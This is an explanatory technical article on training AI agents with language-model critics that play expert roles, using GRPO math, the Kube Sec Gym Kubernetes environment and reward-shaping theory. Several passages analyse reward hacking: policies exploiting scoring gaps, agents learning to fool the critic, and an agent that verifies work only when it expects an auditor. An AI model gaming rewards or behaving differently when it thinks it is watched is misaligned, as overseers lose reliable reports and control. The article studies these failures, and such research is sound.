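# Simulated expert critics as reward for training AI agents, and the risk of standards that shift during training

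## How a simulated expert critic scores an agent

A simulated expert critic is a language model that scores another AI system's work while playing a specified professional role, such as a security auditor or a chief information security officer (CISO). Developers use the scores as reward to train the second system, called the agent, to act in ways that raise them. They use a language model mostly because it can read tens of thousands of attempts during a training run, which a human penetration tester cannot do. In some training environments, the simulated expert also becomes more demanding as the agent improves. Whether this helps depends on how well the scores match what real experts would approve and on how a changing standard affects learning.

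Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring its attempts at tasks. The policy assigns probabilities to possible next actions based on the situation so far. For a language-model agent, an action is usually a piece of text, such as a terminal command. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first observation to success, failure or a limit on the number of steps. The reward is a number attached to a single step or to the whole episode, and training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher reward more probable. A curriculum is a rule that changes the tasks as the policy's results improve, usually by making them harder. A critic, also called a judge, verifier or grader, is any language model that developers prompt or train to score an agent's work.

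### From scores to an update

A reward of 4 means little by itself, since it may be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. Training methods therefore work with an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than some expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, takes the expectation from other attempts at the same task. The policy makes several attempts, each attempt gets a reward r_i, and its advantage is

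A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation computed over the group.

Suppose four attempts score 8, 4, −2 and −2. The mean is 2, so the deviations are 6, 2, −4 and −4. The average squared deviation is 18, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.24. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. The update then makes the text of the first attempt considerably more probable, the second slightly more probable, and the two failures less probable.

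If all four attempts earn −2, every deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Near-ties cause a different problem. Rewards of 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.1 give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as rewards of −2, −2, 4 and 4. A difference of a tenth of a point in the critic's scores, which may be noise, therefore moves the policy as far as the difference between failure and success. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, where the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes an option to skip dividing by the standard deviation, but the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. It also describes a compromise from *Part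 I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, which takes the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the whole batch.

RLinf's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* advises that rewards must be comparable within a group, and this requirement applies to all of these variants. When the critic is a language model, the same critic must score every attempt in the group under the same instructions.

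### One episode in Kube Sec Gym

*Kube Sec Gym*, a 2026 entry for a hackathon on training environments, shows the parts of such a critic unusually clearly. Its developers state that they have not yet trained an agent in it at hackathon scale, so it is an example of a design, not evidence of results. In the project description, the agent's reward climbs from −2.0 in the first episode to +3.95 in the fourth, but these figures illustrate what the developers expect.

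The setting is Kubernetes, software that runs programs in isolated containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Administrators control it with a command-line tool, kubectl. At the start of an episode, Anthropic's model Claude, acting as scenario designer, designs a security fault that targets the agent's known weaknesses, and a program introduces it into a live cluster. The eight classes of fault include a container with unrestricted rights over its host machine (a "privileged" container), a password stored in plain text, a deleted network rule, and a service account with full administrator rights. Harder scenarios combine two or three faults in different parts of the cluster and may add a harmless oddity as a decoy.

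The agent is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba (although the project's headline refers to a 0.6-billion-parameter model). It receives an alert and may issue up to 16 commands. A good episode for a privileged container takes four: the agent lists every running workload, requests a description of the payment service to find the setting that grants excessive rights, changes that setting to false, and reads the configuration back to verify the repair. After each command, a critic, again a Claude model, scores how well the command fits this workflow of scanning, identifying, fixing and verifying. At the end, a programmatic check compares the cluster with a stored secure baseline, and the critic reads the final state and command history to confirm that each fault is fixed. The agent makes eight attempts in parallel, and GRPO converts their total scores into advantages.

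| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Critic's score for each command | −1 to +1 |
| Repeating an earlier command | −0.15 |
| Following the order scan, identify, repair, verify | +0.2 |
| Repairing without an identifying step | −0.3 |
| Clean cluster at the end, more for shorter episodes | +1 to +5 |
| Failed episode | total set to −2 |

If the critic gave the four commands in the repair invented scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the agent would earn 2.4 for those steps, 0.2 for their order and perhaps 4.5 for the clean cluster, for a total of 7.1. The developers expect successful episodes to score between +3 and +8, and they note that GRPO needs this gap between successful episodes and failed ones, which score −2.

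An agent that closes two faults out of three and then runs out of commands ends at −2, the same as an agent that typed nonsense. As described, then, the step scores don't count towards the total of a failed attempt, so a group of eight failures gives no signal, however different the attempts were. An untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model will produce many such groups. Among successful attempts, a long repair can outscore a short, flawless one. If the environment simply adds up the step scores, sixteen commands with an average score of 0.6 earn 9.6 points, or 10.8 with the order bonus and the minimum final bonus, while a flawless four-command repair earns at most 9.2. The deduction for repetition does little to prevent this, since it applies only to commands the agent has already used and is small beside a step score of up to +1. The developers' range of +3 to +8 assumes that this doesn't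 happen, but policies in other training experiments have exploited gaps in their reward, and the environment from which this one was copied ran into a reward plateau under generous scoring.

The double check at the end is meant to catch half-finished repairs, but it also lets the critic reject a correct one. The developers expect the critic to receive truncated descriptions of the cluster and to misread a restored network rule as still missing. They also expect the final scan to sometimes run before the cluster has registered the repair. Such an error at the last step can turn a total of +8 into −2.

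### Three reviewers and two kinds of change

The critic in Kube Sec Gym plays three roles in turn. The compliance auditor scores leniently, gives partial credit for covering some of the required security controls, and offers hints about the relevant control families in standards from NIST, the US standards institute. The penetration tester applies ordinary expectations and rewards finding the exploit chain, the steps an attacker could take from a weak permission to a stolen access token and then to control of the cluster. The chief information security officer (CISO) sets high standards, penalises inefficient audits, and rewards complete coverage and repairs that change as little as possible.

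Only part of this sequence is progressively stricter, although the developers describe the whole sequence that way. Stricter scoring requires more of the same qualities, so every score may fall while the ranking of attempts stays the same, whereas new criteria reward different qualities and can change the ranking. Suppose two attempts both end with a clean cluster. Attempt A uses fourteen commands, several of which trace exactly how the faulty permission leads to administrator rights. Attempt B uses five, makes the smallest possible repair to each fault and never examines the attack route. On the stated criteria, the penetration tester should score A above B, and the CISO should score B above A. Raising the penetration tester's threshold would not reverse the ranking. To satisfy the CISO, an agent that had learned to satisfy the penetration tester would have to unlearn some of what it learned.

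If the agent receives the auditor's hints during the episode, replacing the auditor makes the task harder as well as the scoring stricter, because the agent loses those hints. Meanwhile, the curriculum is moving from single faults to combinations. If average reward falls after such a transition, the cause could be a stricter critic, different criteria, the missing hints or harder faults, and a developer could not tell which from the reward curve alone.

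A related environment for incident response, described in *LEGACY DATASET*, has the same mixture. It offers a junior, a senior and a principal engineer as critics. The junior rewards broad investigation and tolerates false leads, while the principal penalises excessive investigation and rewards a plan for preventing the next incident. Thoroughness therefore raises the reward under the junior and lowers it under the principal. The developers had switched off the language-model critic in the runs shown there, so this too is evidence only of a design.

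In Kube Sec Gym, a failed episode scores −2 whoever the reviewer is, so the auditor's partial credit cannot help an attempt that leaves a fault open. The choice of reviewer can affect only the ranking of successful attempts, and perhaps the final confirmation, if a stricter reviewer is more likely to refuse it.

### Where the idea came from

The theme behind these reviewers came from Snorkel AI, a company that builds training and test data with domain experts. It sponsored a $10,000 prize called "Simulated Experts-in-the-Loop" at the OpenEnv hackathon in San Francisco on 7 and 8 March 2026. The participants' guide describes the task as building an environment that simulates interactions with subject-matter experts "with changing requirements / preferences", and lists it under self-improvement, next to self-play and adaptive curricula. The brief did not mention experts becoming stricter. Every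 entry had to use OpenEnv, a framework that packages an environment behind a few standard commands, mainly one to reset it and one to carry out a step. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation describes the framework as experimental.

The judging criteria gave 40% of the marks to the novelty of the environment, 30% to storytelling, 20% to evidence of training progress such as rising rewards, and 10% to the coherence of the reward and training set-up. They did not include agreement between the simulated experts and real ones. That is understandable for a weekend event, but it means a hackathon entry can meet the brief in full without anyone asking a real security auditor about the simulated auditor's scores.

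Simulated expert critics build on earlier methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" (2022) had a language model make such choices using a short list of written principles, and these replaced human labels on harmlessness. For harmlessness, people now wrote the standard instead of grading answers, as they also do when they create a simulated auditor. Around the same time, researchers at DeepMind, and then at OpenAI, compared supervising final answers in mathematics with supervising every step of the reasoning. The OpenAI group collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and the need for so many labels explains why later developers wanted a language model to do the labelling. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) wrote comments on faults in code for human raters to use, but it sometimes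 reported faults that did not exist.

*AIF-GEN*, a 2025 platform that generates synthetic preference data, is a more recent precursor to the changing standard. Its developers argue that human feedback becomes especially expensive when preferences shift over time, as a student's do during personal tutoring, and they built 18 synthetic datasets for training under such conditions.

### Scoring steps and scoring episodes

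Kube Sec Gym scores commands as well as outcomes because an outcome alone gives little information about which command deserved the credit. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that under episode-level feedback, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. The +1.41 in the earlier example would go equally to the command that exposed the privileged container and to any useless command the agent typed along the way. This evens out over many attempts, because useless commands also appear in failed ones, but eight attempts of sixteen commands each are too few for it to even out much.

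Under step-level feedback, each step has its own reward, and a step's advantage is usually the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onwards. If four commands have normalised rewards of +0.5, −0.2, +1.0 and +0.4, the second has an advantage of +1.2. Training therefore makes it more probable, even though the critic marked it down, because good commands followed it. This is sometimes right, since a clumsy command may make the later ones possible. But if the later commands did not depend on it, training credits it for their success, and the credit assignment problem remains in a milder form.

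For a group of eight attempts of up to sixteen commands each, a critic that scores every command separately needs up to 128 calls, while one that reads each finished attempt once needs eight. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gets step scores with one call per attempt. Its critic receives the task, the numbered steps and the final score together, and labels every step GOOD or BAD.

A critic that reads the finished episode can also see the later consequences of a command, such as a repair that looked correct but broke another program five commands later. It can see the final outcome too, and Zhai and colleagues instruct it to use that outcome when labelling steps. When the final score is positive, a step is GOOD if it contributed to the solution. When the score is zero or negative, a step is GOOD only if it actively corrected or mitigated an error. A sensible opening scan can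 thus be GOOD in a successful attempt and BAD in a failed one, although the agent typed the same command in the same situation. Because the step labels partly depend on the outcome, the two separate reward channels are less independent than they appear.

Zhai and colleagues then trained agents based on two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, using step labels alone, episode scores alone, or both. They tested the agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and BFCL v3, a benchmark of tool use over several turns. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over eight attempts per task.

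| Training reward | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL v3, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL v3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 41.8 |
| Episode score only | 33.6 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 60.3 |
| Step labels only | 20.2 | 51.3 | 42.5 | 63.4 |
| Both | 38.4 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 64.9 |

Combining step labels with the episode score gives the highest result in every column. Step labels alone score well below the episode score alone on AppWorld and slightly above it on BFCL v3, so neither kind of feedback is better in general. The episode score in these runs also came from a language-model critic, while code decided success on the benchmarks. The comparison is therefore between critic feedback on steps and critic feedback on whole episodes, and it does not show how step labels would compare with a programmatic check like the one in Kube Sec Gym. The averages also don't include the spread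 between training runs, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance.

An episode-level critic fails most easily by judging a long transcript too vaguely. In the same project, an episode-level critic with a plain prompt barely improved the agent. Giving the critic scoring principles helped, and giving it a reference solution for comparison brought results close to those from human-curated data. Step-level critics fail by enforcing a procedure. Kube Sec Gym deducts 0.3 for a repair with no step to identify the fault, even when the alert has already named it. Its developers also expect the program that sorts commands into phases to mistake a harmless listing of permissions for a repair, which would penalize the agent for investigating before it acted.

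### A score that mixes usefulness with certainty

In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) use step scores without changing the agent's weights. After each episode, a critic scores every action, and the system stores the situation, the action and the total of the scores from that action onwards. When the agent later meets a similar situation, the system compares the stored totals for each candidate action with the local average and adjusts the agent's action probabilities accordingly.

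For web tasks, the critic first has to state what happened after the action, whether the action was useful, harmful or neutral, and how certain it is. It then gives a score from −3 to +3. A useful action gets +3 if the critic is certain, +2 if somewhat uncertain and +1 if very uncertain. A harmful or useless action gets −3, −2 or −1 in the same way. An action gets 0 if it had no real effect or if the critic cannot decide.

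The mixture makes sense because doubtful judgements should move the agent less. Suppose the critic assigns probability p to an action being useful and 1 − p to its being harmful, and that the two verdicts are worth +3 and −3. The expected score is then 3(2p − 1), which is 3 at p = 1, 2 at p = 5/6, 1 at p = 2/3 and 0 at p = 1/2. The scores can be read this way only if the critic's "somewhat uncertain" judgements are right about five times in six, and the prompt alone doesn't ensure that.

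The scale also doesn't record the size of a benefit. An action earns +3 if the critic is certain it helps, whether it helps a little or solves the task, while a decisive action earns only +1 if the critic can't tell what its effect is. Kube Sec Gym's step score measures how good a command was, but not how certain the critic is. The two scales look alike, but a low positive score means a mediocre command in Kube Sec Gym and an uncertain critic on the other scale. For text-based games, Li and colleagues use another prompt, which ties the size of the score to the game's own points and tells the critic to judge the full chain of consequences.

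A discount factor sets how much later scores count toward an action's total. Each later score is multiplied by the factor once for every step between it and the action. Suppose the critic scores four actions +2, −2, +3 and +3. With the factor of 0.1 that Li and colleagues use for web tasks, the second action's total is −2 + 0.3 + 0.03 = −1.67, and the agent learns to avoid it. The same scores give that action a total of +0.25 with their factor of 0.5 for text games, and +4 with no discount, which is how Zhai and colleagues add up their rewards.

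On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the full method achieved an average success rate of 47.0%, compared with 35.6% for an agent that does not learn. The memory, retrieval and probability adjustments contributed to this gain, as did the step scores. Li and colleagues warn that a critic that misattributes credit will produce inaccurate advantages and may make the policy worse.

### Comments, rewards and value estimates

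A critic can also give written comments. CriticGPT wrote them for human readers, while Kube Sec Gym's auditor writes hints for the agent. A written comment can explain what was wrong, which a number cannot, but it affects behaviour only if the agent reads it and acts on it. The WebArena experiments included Reflexion as a comparison method, in which the agent writes reflections on each episode and receives them at the next attempt. Reflexion raised average success to 41.1%, but on the map website it scored slightly below the agent that does not learn (29.4% against 30.6%), which Li and colleagues attribute to misleading reflections. They also tested two ways of giving the agent the same retrieved experience. On the site-administration tasks, success was 48.4% when the experience was added to the prompt as text and 52.3% when it was used to change the action probabilities directly. This comparison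 is weak evidence about an expert's comments, because it covers only two websites and concerns stored experience, but it does suggest that an agent can fail to act on a correct comment.

The word "critic" has another meaning in older reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the critic is a value estimator that predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given situation, and training measures each action against that prediction. *Part I* uses the word in this sense when it describes GRPO as eliminating the critic. GRPO replaces the value estimator with the group's mean reward, but it still needs a source of rewards, which could be a simulated expert.

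Errors in a reward change what the policy learns to do, while errors in a baseline make learning noisier without changing its average direction. Let b(s) be a value estimate that depends only on the situation s, and let π(a|s) be the probability of action a. Used purely as a baseline, b(s) adds the term b(s) · Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) to the average update. This term equals b(s) · ∇Σ π(a|s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

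The incident-response project shows how easily the two can be confused. *PPO KAGGLE · 381 TASKS* describes a "critic" that estimates value and a separate "judge" that supplies reward in the style of a junior, senior or principal engineer. The training run used the critic but not the judge. Yet the developers' prompt has the critic score a candidate action from 0 to 10, with 9 for an action that directly addresses the root cause. This score rates the action rather than predicting reward from the situation, so the cancellation above does not apply. If the score were literally subtracted as a baseline, it would count most against the actions the model rates highest.

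## Theory: what a change of standard does to the training signal

GRPO compares attempts with one another, so a change that affects every attempt equally never reaches the policy. Suppose a lenient reviewer scores four attempts 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 (all the scores in these examples are illustrative). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.224, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A harsher reviewer who takes 0.3 off every score lowers the mean by 0.3 as well, so the deviations and the advantages stay as they were. A reviewer who halves every score halves both the deviations and the standard deviation, and the division cancels the change. In general, replacing each score r_i with k·r_i + c, where k is positive, gives

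(k·r_i + c − k·mean − c) / (k · standard deviation) = A_i

Both harsher reviewers cut the average reward on the developer's chart from 0.6 to 0.3, but the policy receives the same update as before. If the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation, the constant c still cancels but the factor k does not, so halving the scores halves the update.

### Strictness that changes more than the level

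The change in standard cancels only if it applies to an attempt's reward as a whole. Step scores that add up to a total, as in *Kube Sec Gym*, can break this condition. Suppose one attempt uses four commands worth 0.8 each, for a total of 3.2, and another uses ten commands worth 0.4 each, for a total of 4.0. A stricter critic takes 0.2 off every command, so the longer attempt loses more. The totals become 2.4 and 2.0, and the shorter attempt now scores higher, although the critic ranks every pair of commands as before.

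Scaling causes a similar problem when the reward has other parts, because it can change which attempt scores higher. Suppose attempt A earns 4 points from the critic and 2 for a clean cluster, while attempt B earns 2 from the critic and 4.5 for the cluster. B wins by 6.5 to 6. Doubling only the critic's scores puts A ahead by 10 to 8.5.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes monotonic transformations, which preserve the order of the rewards for single steps, from positive linear scaling, which multiplies them all by one positive constant. The distinction also matters for whole attempts. If a strict reviewer applies a pass mark of 0.8 to the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, they become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the best attempt and −0.58 for each of the others.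 The order of no two attempts has been reversed, but training now discourages the attempt that scored 0.7, which it mildly encouraged before.

A pass mark can also reverse the ranking of policies while preserving the ranking of individual attempts. Suppose one policy always produces work worth 0.7, and another produces work worth 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half, for an average of 0.6. Scored directly, the steady policy is better. With a pass mark of 0.8, the steady policy gets a reward of 0 and the erratic one averages 0.5. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so training with this pass mark favours the erratic policy. A security team might well prefer the steady one, especially if the erratic policy's failures leave a cluster exposed.

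### Bars that every attempt clears, or none

A pass mark provides a training signal only when some attempts in a group pass and others fail. If each attempt passes with probability p, a group of eight contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 15% at p = 0.02 or 0.98. If a reviewer raises the standard so far that the pass rate falls from 50% to 2%, about 85% of groups provide no signal.

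*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model writes tasks for another, and derives a related result for attempts that score 1 or 0. It measures the learning signal by the average squared size of the gradient estimate and finds that, up to constant factors, this is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. That product is the variance of the reward, and it peaks at p = 0.5. The proof assumes that the rest of the gradient has a similar size after successes and failures, and it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, every group with both successes and failures has an average squared advantage of 1, so signal is lost through a growing number of groups whose attempts all score the same, not through smaller updates.

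The same concern applies to graded scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores vary across the outputs a policy is likely to produce. They prove a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold.

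Accuracy, meaning that the critic ranks pairs of outputs correctly, does not prevent this. A critic that scores four attempts 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 may have ranked them perfectly, but the scores barely differ. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrong. An inaccurate model can still improve the policy if it scores a good output well above the rest and the policy already produces that output often enough.

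The proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps, and the comparisons between reward models also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. GRPO's division would turn the scores between 0.50 and 0.53 into full-sized advantages, which helps if the scores are exact. But if repeated scores of the same attempt have a standard deviation of 0.05, real differences make up only about 5% of the variance, and the division also enlarges the noise.

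### Two reviewers in one group

Suppose four attempts deserve scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The auditor scores the two weaker attempts and adds 0.3 to each, while the CISO scores the two stronger ones accurately. The group's scores are then 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, which give advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. The best attempt gets no reinforcement, and the one that deserved 0.6 gets the only penalty, although it was better than both attempts the auditor scored.

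If reviewers are assigned at random, differences in their strictness add noise that averages out over many groups, but if the assignment depends on the attempt, they add bias. For example, an environment might run eight episodes in parallel and look up the current reviewer as each one ends. If the curriculum moves the agent to a stricter reviewer partway through, the long episodes finish last and are scored by the stricter reviewer, so they score lower even when the work is equally good. Choosing the reviewer once per group removes the problem.

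Even then, one reviewer can dominate if the trainer uses the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose the auditor's group and the CISO's group are the same size. Half the auditor's scores are 0.4 and half are 0.6, while half the CISO's are 0.1 and half are 0.9. Both means are 0.5, and the standard deviation of the batch is about 0.29. The auditor's attempts get advantages of ±0.34 and the CISO's get ±1.37, so the CISO has four times the influence only because its scores cover more of the scale.

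### A reversal

Stricter scoring cannot by itself make the policy unlearn an approved method in favour of one that the old reviewer ranked lower. New criteria can. Consider a short repair without a final check and a long repair that the agent verifies, with these illustrative scores:

| Attempt | Auditor's score | CISO's score | Advantage under the auditor | Advantage under the CISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
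| Short repair, no final check | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1 | +1 |
| Long repair, verified | 0.9 | 0.6 | +1 | −1 |

The advantages are calculated for a group with equal numbers of both. The auditor trains the policy to verify its repairs, and the CISO then trains it to stop verifying them. The group's average score is 0.7 under either reviewer, so the reward chart would not show that the standard had changed.

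Suppose training with the auditor has led the agent to verify 90% of its repairs. Its average score is 0.86 with the auditor and drops to 0.62 when the CISO takes over. Further training then cuts verification to 10% and raises the CISO's average to 0.78. On a chart, the dip and recovery look like an agent learning to meet a higher standard, but by the auditor's criteria the agent's average has fallen from 0.86 to 0.54. The mathematics doesn't determine which reviewer is right, though the auditor's standard is easier to justify if half-finished repairs are common.

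The more thoroughly the agent learned the old lesson, the more slowly it unlearns it. If it verifies 99% of its repairs, a group of eight contains an unverified one only about 8% of the time. In the other groups every repair is verified, so the CISO has no difference in verification to reward. The switch can therefore look harmless for a long time before the agent's behaviour changes.

With enough training, the last reviewer in such a sequence decides the outcome, and earlier reviewers matter mainly because they set the starting point for the last stage. A fixed blend of the reviewers' scores instead keeps the target constant during training. If the auditor's score has weight w and the CISO's has weight 1 − w, the verified repair leads by 0.4w − 0.2(1 − w), or 0.6w − 0.2, so it stays ahead as long as the auditor's weight is above one third.

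### Whether the agent can see who is scoring

If nothing in the agent's input identifies the reviewer, the same command in the same situation earns different rewards at different times. The reward is non-stationary, meaning it changes over time in a way the agent cannot observe. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) describes a similar effect among agents that learn side by side. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, so the environment appears to change as the others learn.

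GRPO avoids part of this problem because it computes a new baseline for each group, so it carries over no value estimate from the previous reviewer. But it cannot produce one policy that suits both reviewers. If the two reviewers from the reversal example score alternate groups, an agent that always verifies averages 0.75 and one that never verifies averages 0.65, so training favours verification even though the CISO marks it down every time.

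Naming the reviewer in the prompt makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent sees. It also lets the agent get a higher average reward, 0.85, by verifying its work for the auditor and skipping the check for the CISO. Training then pushes the agent towards a separate behaviour for each reviewer, and may produce an agent that verifies its work only when it expects an auditor. In deployment the prompt may not name a reviewer, and training has not determined which behaviour the agent will show in that case.

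Leaving out the compliance auditor's name may not hide its identity from the agent. If the auditor's hints reach the agent during the episode, their presence identifies the auditor as clearly as the name would.

### When the critic's scores move the curriculum

Many adaptive environments use success rates to decide when to make tasks harder. If the critic decides what counts as success, its mistakes affect the choice of tasks as well as the reward. Let q be the share of tasks the agent really solves, f the share of failures the critic wrongly passes, and m the share of real successes it wrongly rejects. The measured success rate is

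measured rate = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

With q = 0.3, f = 0.5 and m = 0.05, the measured rate is 63.5%. A curriculum that promotes the agent at 60% would count these tasks as mastered, although the agent fails 70% of them. If the harder tasks then cut real success from 30% to 10%, the measured rate falls only to 54.5%, which makes a collapse look like a small setback.

A curriculum that targets a particular success rate does no better. If the target is 50% and the critic has f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the curriculum settles on tasks that the agent actually solves one time in three. If f is 0.6, the measured rate is still 60% when the agent solves nothing, so a task designer aiming for 50% will keep making tasks harder without reaching its target. Training can also raise f, because GRPO gives an attempt that fools the critic the same reinforcement as one that succeeds.

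The double check at the end of an episode in Kube Sec Gym gives some protection here, but it makes rejecting a correct repair the more likely error. If the agent repairs 80% of clusters and the critic rejects 30% of correct repairs, the measured success rate is 56%. A stricter critic lowers that rate further, even if the agent hasn't changed. If the curriculum responds with easier tasks, average reward recovers, and the recovery may be mistaken for learning.

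When reward falls after a promotion, two extra measurements help separate the effects of a worse agent, harder tasks and a stricter critic. Suppose the average drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The developer has the new critic rescore the attempts from before the promotion, and they average 0.6. The developer also runs the current agent on the old tasks with the old critic, and it averages 0.8 again. The agent has therefore not become worse by the old standard. The stricter critic accounts for about 0.2 of the drop, and the harder tasks for about 0.1. This split is approximate because a strict critic may mark down attempts at hard tasks more than attempts at easy ones.

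### GenEnv's result on ranking tasks

Guo and colleagues give a mathematical argument for choosing tasks by measured success. Their task-writing model earns

R = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²)

where p̂ is the agent's measured success rate on a batch of task variations, α is the target rate, which they set at 0.5, and β controls how quickly the reward drops away from the target. They then compare two types of task whose true success rates lie at distances Δ₁ and Δ₂ from the target, with Δ₁ the smaller. If the agent makes at least n independent attempts at each, the probability that the measured rates put the two types in the wrong order, or tie them, is at most

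4 · exp(−(2/9)(Δ₂ − Δ₁)²n)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average differs from its expected value, to limit the chance that either measured rate differs from its true value by more than a third of the gap Δ₂ − Δ₁. If neither does, the measured rates are in the same order as the true ones.

The chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the bound is loose for small samples. With a gap of 0.3 and eight attempts per task type, the bound is about 3.4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Lowering it to 5% takes 220 attempts per type. Actual errors will be rarer than the bound, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a curriculum that reacts to eight attempts.

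The theorem also assumes that the agent's policy stays fixed during the attempts and that the success signal is correct. In GenEnv, success means an exact match for structured actions such as calls to a program, and similarity to a reference answer for free text. If a critic's opinion replaces these measures, p̂ converges on the rate at which the critic passes attempts. Suppose the agent solves half of one task type, and the critic passes every success plus 60% of the failures, for a measured rate of 80%. On another type, the agent solves only 10%, but the critic passes every success plus 45% of the failures, for a measured rate of 50.5%. The curriculum will favor the type the agent can hardly solve, and running more attempts makes this wrong ranking more likely. Human labels on a sample of attempts can correct the measured rates.

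When training holds the success rate near 50%, the rate no longer measures progress, even if the signal is accurate. In Guo and colleagues' training run, the rate rose from 13.8% to between 40% and 60% and stayed there for most of training. To show that the tasks were getting harder, they tracked the length of the responses required of the agent, which grew from 137 to 204 tokens. They measured the agent itself on separate benchmarks. A critic that keeps raising its pass mark so that half the attempts fail would create the same problem.

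### Step scores that leave the best policy unchanged

A step-level critic adds rewards along the way, and these can change which behaviour earns most over a whole episode. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. It starts from a potential Φ(s), a number attached to each state of the environment, such as an estimate of how close a cluster is to being secure. Moving from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

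F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every course of action from the same start, so the best one remains the best.

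For a Kubernetes repair with γ = 1, let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.2 after a scan, 0.5 once the agent has identified the fault, 0.8 after the repair and 0 when the episode closes. The extra rewards are then +0.2, +0.3, +0.3 and −0.8, which sum to zero. An agent that undoes its repair and repeats it loses 0.3 and gains 0.3, so it cannot profit from repeating the cycle. Without such a restriction, it might. In a 1998 experiment, an agent that earned extra reward for progress towards a goal on a bicycle learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

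The condition is also necessary in general. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make an inferior policy look best. A free-form score may still be harmless in a particular task, but this is not guaranteed.

Ng and colleagues' result covered fixed potentials. Devlin and Kudenko extended it to potentials that change during learning, which is closer to the case of a reviewer with shifting standards. Their formula adds the time of each visit:

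F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The sum still telescopes, provided that the deduction on leaving a state uses the value from the agent's arrival. Suppose the auditor rates a state at 0.5 when the agent reaches it, and the CISO then takes over and rates it at 0.3. The environment has to deduct 0.5 when the agent moves on. If it deducts the CISO's 0.3 instead, the agent keeps 0.2 just because the reviewer changed while it was in that state.

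To test the result, Devlin and Kudenko trained an agent in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potentials tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Although the potentials kept changing, the agents still learned the shortest route over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes. They took longer than the agent without added rewards, because the guarantee covers the best policy, not the time needed to find it.

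In a game for two learners, the added rewards affected which stable outcome the learners reached. Pairs trained without added rewards settled on the best joint strategy less than 10% of the time, and pairs trained with random potentials did so more often. These agents worked in tiny environments and stored a value for every action in every state. A guarantee about the optimum is less useful for a language model whose training stops well short of any optimum.

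### Why free-form step scores lack the guarantee

When GRPO computes advantages from the total reward of each attempt, potential-based shaping has no effect if γ is 1. All attempts in a group begin in the same state, so the shaping terms add −Φ(s₀) to every total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. When each step has its own advantage, the shaping terms from that step onwards sum to −Φ(s), where s is the state before the action. This sum acts as a baseline, so it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the trainer doesn't rescale the step rewards first.

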